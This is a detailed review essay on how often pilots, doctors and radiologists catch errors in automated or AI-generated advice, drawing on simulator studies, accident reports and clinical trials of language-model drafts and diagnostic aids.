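A pilot can check an engine warning against a gauge, but advice about a route is harder to check because the pilot has to think of a better route. Thirty airline pilots planned routes with an experimental program that Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) built and described in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. In one version, pilots sketched routes around bad weather and the computer calculated the consequences, such as fuel use. In others, the computer could propose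 a route, either when the pilot asked or as soon as the problem arose.

Seeing the computer's suggested route early drew pilots towards it, even in a case where the program's simplified weather model made it a poor choice. Layton and colleagues call this weakness brittleness, meaning that a program can work well until it meets a situation its designers did not anticipate. The pilots had the expertise to find a better route, but a pilot's judgement is a much less useful check if the machine's answer has already shaped it. Sketching a route before seeing the suggestion would keep the pilot's judgement more independent, though it would take some extra time.

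The clearest measurement of how much wrong advice harms pilots' performance comes from an experiment on aircraft icing. Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, and the two kinds of stall require nearly opposite responses. For a wing stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, whereas for a tail stall the pilot pulls the nose up. A pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis can therefore make the situation worse, even with a quick and skilful response.

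In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed information about the icing, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond to it. The experimenters varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the type of icing was familiar, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on.

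Pilots stalled in 30% of encounters without an aid, 18% with an accurate aid, and 89% with an inaccurate one. Per 100 encounters, an accurate aid prevented about 12 stalls and an inaccurate one added about 59. By the break-even formula, an aid would have to be accurate in more than about 83% of encounters for these pilots to do better with it than without it. The threshold for Skitka's students was about 77%.

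In icing conditions, pilots without an aid avoided a stall 70% of the time, while those whose aid was wrong did so only 11% of the time. These figures don't give a catch rate, because a pilot could realise that the aid was wrong and still stall. The pilots had very little time to look for other evidence.

Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information did more harm on the command display than on the status display, especially when the icing was unfamiliar. This seems intuitive, since a pilot who is told only where the ice is must still choose a response, and might notice then that something doesn't fit. However, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) did not find this disadvantage for command displays in a later icing experiment, in which some pilots also saw how confident the system was. The evidence that wrong advice is harmful is much stronger than the evidence that status displays protect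 against it.

### From simulators to real flights

The studies all show that wrong automation can mislead trained pilots, but their percentages are poor estimates of what happens on airline flights. The samples are small. Sarter and Schroeder's 27 pilots flew 540 approaches in total, but only nine pilots used each display, so one unusually good or bad pilot could noticeably shift a group's average.

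The experimenters also planted the failures, which could bias the results in either direction. Pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they may check more than they would on an uneventful flight. But they also spend much of their simulator training responding to emergencies that an instructor has set up, where a fire warning nearly always means there is a fire. Some of the pilots who shut down a healthy engine may have been treating the false warning as another exercise.

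It is also uncertain how pilots would perform in real danger. *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items* points out that pilots do not experience a simulated emergency as life-threatening, because the instructor can reset the simulator. Modern aircraft are so reliable that the average airline pilot has little experience of real emergencies, and the paper suggests that a pilot could perform like a novice in one. The stakes might make some pilots more careful, but fear is unlikely to help them interpret ambiguous gauge readings.

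The effect of time pressure is better documented. Mosier describes an experiment in which she and her colleagues gave pilots conflicting information about a fault. The pilots took longer to diagnose it, opened more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. So the results of the icing experiment may apply to an approach in bad weather but exaggerate the danger during a long cruise, when a crew has several minutes to investigate.

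Similar mistakes also happen outside simulators. In December 1994 a commuter aircraft crashed near Raleigh-Durham airport in North Carolina, killing both pilots and 13 of the passengers. According to Flight Safety Digest (1999), a brief change in engine torque had triggered an ignition light. The captain wrongly concluded that an engine had failed and lost control while trying to abandon the landing. The accident prompted a two-year industry study of crews' inappropriate responses to engine malfunctions.

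A single crash can't show how often crews recognize a misleading light. Incident reports are far more numerous, and in the United States pilots can send them confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Nowinski et al. (2003) read 1,299 of these reports, a random 20% of those about airline operations in 2001, to study pilots' memory errors. They caution that the reports are voluntary and not necessarily representative.

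Researchers cannot use these reports to work out what share of automation errors pilots catch, because they have no count of the errors that go unreported. A pilot who never notices an error has nothing to report, and one who notices at once and presses a button may not think it worth reporting. Suppose 1,000 reports describe crews who caught an automation error late. The true catch rate could be 99% if crews corrected 100,000 other errors without reporting them, or below 50% if a few thousand went unnoticed and did no harm.

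The reports can still give some idea of how pilots check and where they go wrong. Mosier summarises a study by Jacobson and Mosier, which found that pilots who reported equipment problems more often described comparing indicators to reach a diagnosis, while those who reported traffic conflicts in good visibility tended to describe reacting to what they saw. Mosier and colleagues cite other analyses of pilots' errors, which found that pilots often overlooked or misread an important cue, and less often failed to combine information they had taken in. Phantom memory is a reason to be careful with all such accounts, since a pilot who acted on a false warning might sincerely report that other instruments had confirmed it.

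### Letting the aircraft compare the instruments

Aircraft do some of this checking automatically. Many airliners compare the captain's and first officer's airspeed readings and display a warning if they differ. Some alerting systems also check their own inputs and, as Berman and colleagues explain, can withhold or withdraw an alert if their programming classifies the data behind it as unreliable. For the faults it covers, automatic comparison checks the second source and detects the disagreement, two steps that people in the experiments often missed.

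The crew still have to respond, and fixed procedures make that easier. If the airspeed readings are unreliable, for example, pilots can set a known combination of nose angle and engine power that gives a safe speed. They don't have to decide immediately which display to believe, so a mistake in that judgement matters less.

*Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) examined two decades of airline accidents for Boeing and argued that electronic checklists reduce or eliminate several errors that crews make with paper ones, such as skipping a line. Boeing sells aircraft with electronic checklists, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sensible and doesn't conflict with the 1992 experiment. Software is good at tracking which steps a crew has completed. In the experiment, it did harm when it sensed the aircraft's condition and steered crews towards the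 wrong engine.

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors measuring the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but a flight-control system called MCAS used only one at a time. In the aircraft's two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, attribute the accidents to the crews' inability to overcome MCAS's effects. Comparing the two sensors could have stopped MCAS from acting on the false reading, before the pilots had to diagnose anything. This would not help if both sensors were wrong in the same way.

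Automatic comparison can fail, but a crew may still save the aircraft. In August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing away from Perth when its speed display showed it close to both its maximum speed and a stall. The autopilot pitched the nose up, and the indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that a unit with several acceleration sensors, designed to ignore faulty ones, had started using data from one that had failed four years earlier. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The crew then checked their speed and altitude with air traffic control and returned safely to Perth.

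The conflict in that case was unusually obvious, because an aircraft in normal flight should not be about to fly too fast and too slowly at once. Pilots have also recovered when the automation gave no warning. Green's *A Review of Pilot Ability to Assess Inflight Icing Hazards* describes a 1988 flight in Wisconsin on which a commuter aircraft began to shake and then rolled sharply, although no stall warning had sounded. The captain was still asking whether there was ice on the aircraft as it rolled, but the crew regained control after losing 600 feet. They were responding to a violent movement, which is much easier to notice than a discrepancy on a display.

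In October 2013, ice blocked an airspeed probe on a Boeing 757 approaching Dublin, and the crew mistakenly responded as though the aircraft were stalling. They did so even though the aircraft had other sources of airspeed data. Seventeen people had minor injuries and the aircraft was substantially damaged, according to AeroSafety World's *False Cues Prompt 'Stall Recoveries'* (2016), which summarises the official investigation.

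### AI advice in the cockpit

Newer studies have begun to test AI advice on pilots, but they focus more on how pilots use the advice than on how many of its errors pilots catch. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested with 32 professional pilots AI support for diversions, in which a crew has to choose another airport. It compared a system that recommended airports, one that kept pilots informed about their options throughout the flight, and one that did both. Continuous information helped pilots consider factors that the system didn't cover, and combining it with recommendations made their decisions faster. As with Layton's planning program, pilots may judge a recommendation better if they have already thought about the alternatives.

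Workload may undo some of that benefit. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army study, found that people complied with the automation more when their workload was higher. Their stated trust in it did not predict how much they used it. An airline would therefore learn little by asking its pilots whether they would question an AI system's advice. It would do better to give them wrong advice during a busy approach in a simulator and record what they check.

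## Doctors reviewing text written by language models

A false fire warning contains a single claim, which a pilot can check against a handful of gauges, but a discharge letter may contain twenty, about symptoms, doses, dates and what to do next. If each claim has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, about 18% of such letters contain at least one error. A doctor who checks nineteen of the claims can still miss an error in the twentieth.

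Checking is also harder to verify when a text makes many claims. A doctor might shorten the opening and add a kind sentence at the end, but leave a wrong dose in the middle. A hospital that judged reviews by the number of edits would wrongly record this one as careful.

A language model's wording may give doctors fewer clues to its errors than a letter from a junior colleague, who might write vaguely about whatever he didn't understand. The model is fluent even when it is wrong. This could well make doctors more likely to accept its errors, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested the idea directly. Researchers could test it fairly simply by planting the same errors in confident and hesitant drafts, then comparing how often doctors catch them.

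To catch an omission, the doctor has to work out what a good reply would contain and notice what is missing, much as the pilots using the route planner had to think of a better route.

Language models also give reasons for their conclusions, which can expose a wrong answer if they are bad but make it more convincing if they are plausible. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on research in which primary care doctors and members of the public judged images of skin. The research suggested that adding an explanation to an AI's recommendation can sometimes do more harm than good.

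### Eighteen replies to patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues put errors into replies to patients and counted how many doctors fixed them. Patient portals are the websites and apps through which patients write to their doctors. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help with portal inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

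In a simulation, 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, edited the replies as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One had a typing error in the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not treat a patient's signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

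According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* notes that the average doctor missed about two-thirds of the errors. Only one doctor dealt with all four.

Seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35% to 45%) sent each wrong draft unedited. So for each error, at least four doctors edited the draft but left the error in.

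The ketoacidosis draft comes closest to a pure omission, and only five doctors caught it. But at most seven caught each of the other errors, including the misspelled drug name. With 20 doctors, the experiment could not detect a moderate difference between kinds of error, but it gives little reason to think that doctors reliably catch errors visible in the text. Ignorance seems unlikely to explain the ketoacidosis misses, since primary care doctors learn to recognise the condition and had the patient's message to read.

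No group of doctors answered the same messages without drafts, so the error rate without drafts is unknown. Some doctors might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug anyway, but a doctor writing her own reply would be unlikely to make the same typing error.

Ninety-five per cent of the doctors found the drafts helpful, 90% considered them trustworthy and 75% thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were sound. That fits the feedback loop in which people check a reliable machine less, but the experiment could not test it because every doctor saw the same proportion of bad drafts, four in 18. In practice, doctors might catch a smaller share of errors because errors may be rarer, or a larger share because a missed error could kill a child.

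### Drafts that doctors discard or rewrite

Doctors who use these tools with real patients seem much choosier. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafting tools and nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them.

Low use of drafts protects patients, because an error in a discarded draft does no harm even if the doctor never noticed it. Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 replies and 70 contain a serious error. If doctors use every draft and catch a third of the errors, about 47 wrong replies go out. If they use only 200 drafts, chosen roughly at random, and catch the same share of errors, about nine do. These figures leave out the mistakes doctors make in the 800 replies they write themselves. The protection lasts only while doctors find most drafts not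 worth using, and hospitals buy the tool so that doctors will use its drafts.

Heavy editing is weaker evidence that doctors catch errors. In Biro's simulation, several doctors edited each wrong draft without fixing it. Doctors also edit for many other reasons. For instance, the scoping review found that drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, so some of the edits probably shortened them.

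*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), an analysis from Dartmouth College by Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, suggests how much of the editing may be a matter of preference. The researchers trained models on about 144,000 conversations between patients and their doctors from 2020 to 2024, and built three test sets, 700 examples in all, from the remaining 2,000. The hospital did not let them use the models for live messages, and no clinician edited a draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes the work differently, as a study of 146,000 conversations on a portal that uses AI to draft doctors' replies.

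For each test message, Seegmiller and colleagues had a reply that a clinician had written. A separate language model compared this reply with an AI draft, sentence by sentence. Anything missing from the draft counted as something the clinician would have to add, and anything extra as something to delete. This gives two measures: precision (*P*), the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and recall (*R*), the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

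score = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro given instructions on what a good reply contains, had a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and an average score of 0.26. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the average score as 26% less editing. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the score was 0.24. By this measure, doctors would rewrite about three-quarters of a competent colleague's reply, so how much they rewrite an AI draft is a poor measure of how many errors they find in it.

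Models without special instructions or training tended to answer when a clinician would have asked something first. They asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies, and about medication in 5%, compared with 30%. They gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies, and proposed a plan in 82%, compared with 19%.

In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI suggested telling her that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication, whereas a doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. The AI's suggestion isn't obviously false, so a doctor reviewing it would have had to think of pregnancy unprompted. The doctor in the example did, but hadn't read a draft first.

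### Trained doctors and flawed advice

Doctors have more reason to think hard about a diagnosis than about a reply to a patient, which is often routine work they want to finish quickly. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors registered in Pakistan on diagnosis. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional resources whenever they wanted.

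Half of the doctors received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Three doctors who did not know each participant's group then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

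Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 11.6 points. The trial's main result is a larger difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), estimated with a statistical model that adjusts for factors other than the advice.

Both figures are averages over six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 23 points on the cases it affected, or 28 after adjustment. Doctors' first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% of the time in the group given error-free advice and 76.1% in the group given flawed advice. By the same reasoning, the second group would have got the diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with errors. Some of these doctors never looked at the advice, so the 62% doesn't measure how often doctors caught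 the errors.

The trial also cannot show that flawed advice made doctors worse than they would have been on their own, because both groups had ChatGPT. One group had good advice on all six cases and the other on only three, so some of the gap between their scores would probably have appeared even if ChatGPT had given no advice on the other three. The flawed set of recommendations helped doctors overall if they would have scored 70% without AI, but harmed them if they would have scored 80%.

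In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. If so, the doctors might have done just as badly with a mistaken textbook or colleague, and "automation bias" would be a misleading name for the result. Researchers could test this by giving doctors the same wrong advice, word for word, and attributing it to ChatGPT, a senior colleague or a reference book. They could measure how much the advice harmed reasoning in each case by including a group that received no advice.

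An earlier experiment with X-rays made part of that comparison by varying whether the advice was accurate and whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human, according to *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*. Inaccurate advice misled doctors under either label. *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?* reports that 27% of radiologists and 41% of less experienced doctors gave a wrong diagnosis after receiving inaccurate advice.

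These results support the reply, at least as far as the label is concerned. But consulting a real colleague differs from reading an AI's advice in more than the label. The researchers point out that doctors often ask a colleague only after forming a first impression of the case, and then discuss it together. That discussion may reveal a colleague's mistake, whereas a paragraph of advice on a screen is easier to accept as it stands.

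The effect of wrong advice can also vary. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 trained doctors and a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of six cases. Doctors who also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a warning light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models, scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations.

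### The 223 doctors

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes the two experiments behind reports that 223 doctors kept trusting an AI after patients' outcomes had contradicted it. The doctors, 105 in one experiment and 118 in the other, were recruited online and imagined treating 60 patients with a fictional disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The doctors chose whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

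In one experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive. Doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the rest, although the correct rating was 50 for both groups.

The labels looked accurate when doctors followed them. More of the patients labelled sensitive got the drug, and for that reason alone, about 65% of them recovered at those treatment rates, compared with 48% of the others. To see that the labels were wrong, a doctor had to compare recovery among only the treated patients in each group. The doctors had no other source to consult, so the evidence they needed to check the AI came partly from their own treatment decisions.

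This excuse is weaker in the other experiment. The drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The average doctor left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of those 19 recover. Yet doctors rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other, when the right answer was zero. Some may have been rating how often treated patients recovered, which would explain the 67.6 but not the 47.2.

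The AI probably had little to do with it. The experiments had no comparison group with labels from a human expert, and doctors' attitudes towards AI had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in members of the public using a classification that was not presented as AI-based. The experiments are good evidence that doctors can fail to learn from outcomes, but they used a two-word label, so they are weak evidence of how doctors would read a page of prose.

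### Advice that comes with citations

Many medical AI tools now cite sources, which should make cross-checking easier. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer of an AI system called CORA. CORA searches guidelines and a textbook, and shows the passages behind its answer. The doctors had to judge whether each passage supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

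Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Readers can also use the published counts to calculate their accuracy separately for cases where CORA was right and cases where it was wrong.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right alone | Doctor right after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 | 577 |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 | 31 |
| All | 736 | 521 | 608 |

When CORA was wrong, doctors ended with the right answer 34% of the time, close to the catch rate in Biro's simulation. Unlike in that simulation, doctors here also answered the same questions before seeing CORA's answers, and they were right only 52% of the time. In 44 of the 92 cases, the doctor was wrong before seeing CORA's answer and stayed wrong. In the other 48, doctors abandoned a right answer 17 times.

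The passages that CORA cited seem to have strongly affected whether doctors kept a right answer when CORA's was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the passages supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues think that doctors often failed to distinguish passages that established the answer from passages that were only about the right disease and drug.

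That explanation is plausible, but the numbers are small and the researchers did not control how convincing the citations were. Doctors who already doubted their own answer may have been quicker to think the citations supported CORA's. Questions on which a wrong answer comes with convincing citations may also be harder in general. An experiment that showed doctors the same wrong answers with good citations, irrelevant citations or none would separate these possibilities.

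Doctors also rejected a lot of good advice. Reviewing CORA's advice improved their own answers, but CORA alone was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so they would have done better still by copying it every time. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right, mostly because they kept their own wrong answer, and with a right answer in only 31 where CORA was wrong. In the earlier formula, *w* (CORA's error rate) was 12.5% and the residual error after the doctors' review was 17.4%.

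Doctors also made little use of good advice in a 2024 trial with an older model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, with a median score of 76% for those who used the language model and 74% for those who didn't. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors have made better use of a model on other tasks. NEJM Clinician reports that in a trial with 92 doctors, those who could use GPT-4 did significantly better on difficult questions about testing and treatment than those who had only conventional resources.

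All of these trials used written cases or exam questions. A dermatologist with a real patient can look at the skin again, order a biopsy or ask the patient to come back in a week. Those options might help the dermatologist reject a wrong answer, and would also provide more ways to confirm a right one.

### When the model comments on the doctor's work

The largest studies with real patients come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, reads what clinicians enter in the patient's record and comments on it, with a red alert for anything it rates as wrong or harmful. A clinician who ignores a bad comment keeps her own plan. Inattention is therefore less likely to let the tool's mistakes through than when a doctor reviews a draft written by AI, because any error she overlooks in the draft goes to the patient.

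In a study of about 40,000 visits, Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, 2025). These results required a version of the tool that fitted the clinic's routine and an active effort to persuade staff to use it.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients in the same network recovered better when clinicians used the tool. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, to work with or without it. Expert reviewers judged that officers with the tool wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

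Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have helped patients a little or not at all. Most patients in primary care get better anyway, so reducing errors might prevent few treatment failures.

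An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 outputs that had come with red alerts and rated 42 of them as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Even if they rejected all 42 of the outputs the panel faulted, they also rejected 190 of the other 958, or about a fifth. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. Officers followed all or none of the advice in only 42.7% of cases, so the panel must have faulted many decisions to follow only part of it.

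## How far expertise protects, and whether it lasts

The clinical officers in Kenya had three-year diplomas, and many participants in the other experiments were students. A specialist with ten years of practice might catch far more of an AI's errors, because she has seen thousands of cases and can tell when an answer doesn't fit. Radiology is a good field for testing this because radiologists at every career stage can judge the same images, and the experimenters usually know the right answer.

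### Radiologists with a simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what a patient needs next. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists thought an AI system had produced, but no AI was involved. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

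| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the "AI" was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 5 very experienced | nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The group sizes and months of experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The last column is a weighted average of the two columns before it.

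When the system's rating was wrong, the very experienced radiologists still gave the right one more than twice as often as the beginners. All three experience groups did about equally well when the system was right, so the very experienced group wasn't distrusting it in general. That group had only five members, but their scores were close together, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. Even so, they gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the system did. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch said he had not expected this of highly experienced readers.

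The beginners were right about 80% of the time with correct advice and about 20% with wrong advice. Nobody rated the mammograms without advice, so the difference doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did. Suppose that beginners working alone would have got 40% of the 12 difficult images right and the very experienced readers 65%. Wrong advice would then have lowered both groups' accuracy by about 20 points, and the experts' advantage would come entirely from being better at reading mammograms. With other baselines, experience might protect a lot or even make readers more vulnerable.

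The beginners also had some reason to defer. They typically rated the system's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two. A beginner who copied all of the system's ratings would have scored 70%, compared with the 62% that beginners scored. The very experienced group was the only one to outperform the system, by a small margin.

*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a 30% error rate is much higher than that of systems in clinical use. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, either. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can sway experts, but not how often it does so in a clinic. Experience would also make less difference with a more accurate system. If the system were right 95% of the time and the accuracies in the table stayed the same, the gap in overall accuracy between the most and least experienced groups would shrink from nearly ten percentage points to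 about four.

### False marks and missing marks

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used a commercial AI system that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in brain arteries. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the marks and once without. The mammography experiment had no unaided readings.

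On half of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel. Inexperienced radiologists were certain that these spots were clear in 19 of 30 ratings without the marks but only 7 of 30 with them, and they recommended more follow-up scans when they saw the marks. Very experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 ratings with or without the marks. Each group had only three readers, so individual differences could explain some of this. The AI also helped the inexperienced radiologists, who found all the aneurysms with it and 69% without it.

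An expert can dismiss a false mark by looking at the spot and recognising a harmless loop. If the AI misses something, no mark shows her where to look. Many of the radiologists in the aneurysm study assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and they worried little about misses.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested professional readers on such misses. Twenty readers judged 60 cases, half with cancer, using printouts on which older software had marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cancers that the software missed. The readers detected so few of these that the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the software's marks, to find out whether the images were too hard.

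| What the software had done | Cancers | Detected by readers with marks | Detected by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

When six cancers that were probably invisible on the mammograms were excluded, readers detected 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it. The difficulty of the images therefore doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

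The two groups may have differed in other ways, however, because the researchers recruited the second only after seeing the first group's results. Readers with the software detected fewer cancers even among those the software had marked correctly, and a correct mark is unlikely to have made them miss a cancer. They also called back fewer healthy women for tests. This suggests that they may have been more reluctant to call anyone back, which would account for some of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers.

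The readers had used the software before and knew that it rarely missed a cancer. It also marked about two spots on a typical case, so a case with no marks looked especially safe. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched these cases less carefully, or may have noticed a faint sign and taken the lack of a mark to mean it was harmless.

A more recent eye-tracking study supports the first explanation. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also spent less time looking at those cases. The experimenters included unusually many AI errors, so the size of the fall may be different in ordinary screening.

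Expertise may therefore protect people better against a machine's false alarms than against its failures to flag real problems. The mammography experiment partly supports this, since beginners were significantly more likely than the other groups to follow the AI when it rated an image as more suspicious than it was. But the evidence comes mostly from comparing small studies that used different tasks. A better test would expose the same novices and experts to both kinds of error.

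### Differences that experience doesn't predict

Radiologists with similar experience can respond very differently to the same AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a real AI system. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings on a scale from 0 to 100. With the AI, the half who benefited most reduced their average error by about 0.5 points, while the other half's error grew by about 0.4. Both changes were modest relative to unaided errors, which ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

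Neither years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, nor familiarity with AI tools predicted which radiologists would benefit. When the researchers combined all three factors, the radiologists they expected to gain less improved by 0.09 points, and those they expected to gain more by 0.07. The accuracy of the AI's predictions mattered much more.

This doesn't contradict the mammography results, because Yu and colleagues measured the AI's overall effect. An expert might lose less than a beginner when the AI is wrong but also gain less when it is right, leaving both with the same net benefit. A hospital that wants to know which of its radiologists catch the AI's errors would have to test them on cases where the AI is wrong.

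A study of who benefits most from AI has to measure unaided skill and benefit on separate cases. When Yu and colleagues measured both on the same images, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more. With separate images, the relationship was no longer significant. Someone who does badly on a set of images partly through bad luck will probably do better on a second attempt, with or without AI.

The same problem could affect one of the more surprising findings about expertise. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a trial in which 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without the older marking software. The software had no significant effect on average. But when the six readers who were best at telling cancers from healthy cases used it, their detection rate for the 15 difficult cancers was 14.5 percentage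 points lower. The other 44 readers' detection rate for the 45 easier cancers was 1.6 points higher with the software.

If this is right, the best readers' accuracy suffers most when a machine fails on hard cases. However, the researchers set the cutoffs between groups after seeing the results, and they identified the best readers from unaided scores on the same mammograms. They argue that luck in those scores is unlikely to explain the finding. Still, the loss is only about 13 of 90 decisions, so the study needs repeating with new readers.

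Reviews of newer systems cover too few experts to settle how far expertise protects. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a 2025 review, describes several studies in which less experienced readers gained more from AI, but many of the studies had only one reader at a given level of experience. A 2026 review of lung scans, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, found only one study that separately reported how AI affected senior readers' detection rates.

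### Ten decisions about autism

Most of this evidence concerns images, but *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared trainees and trained clinicians on written records. Twenty-one clinicians, 11 of whom had completed their medical training, each read the records of four children and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, software suggested an answer and underlined sentences that seemed to match the diagnostic criteria.

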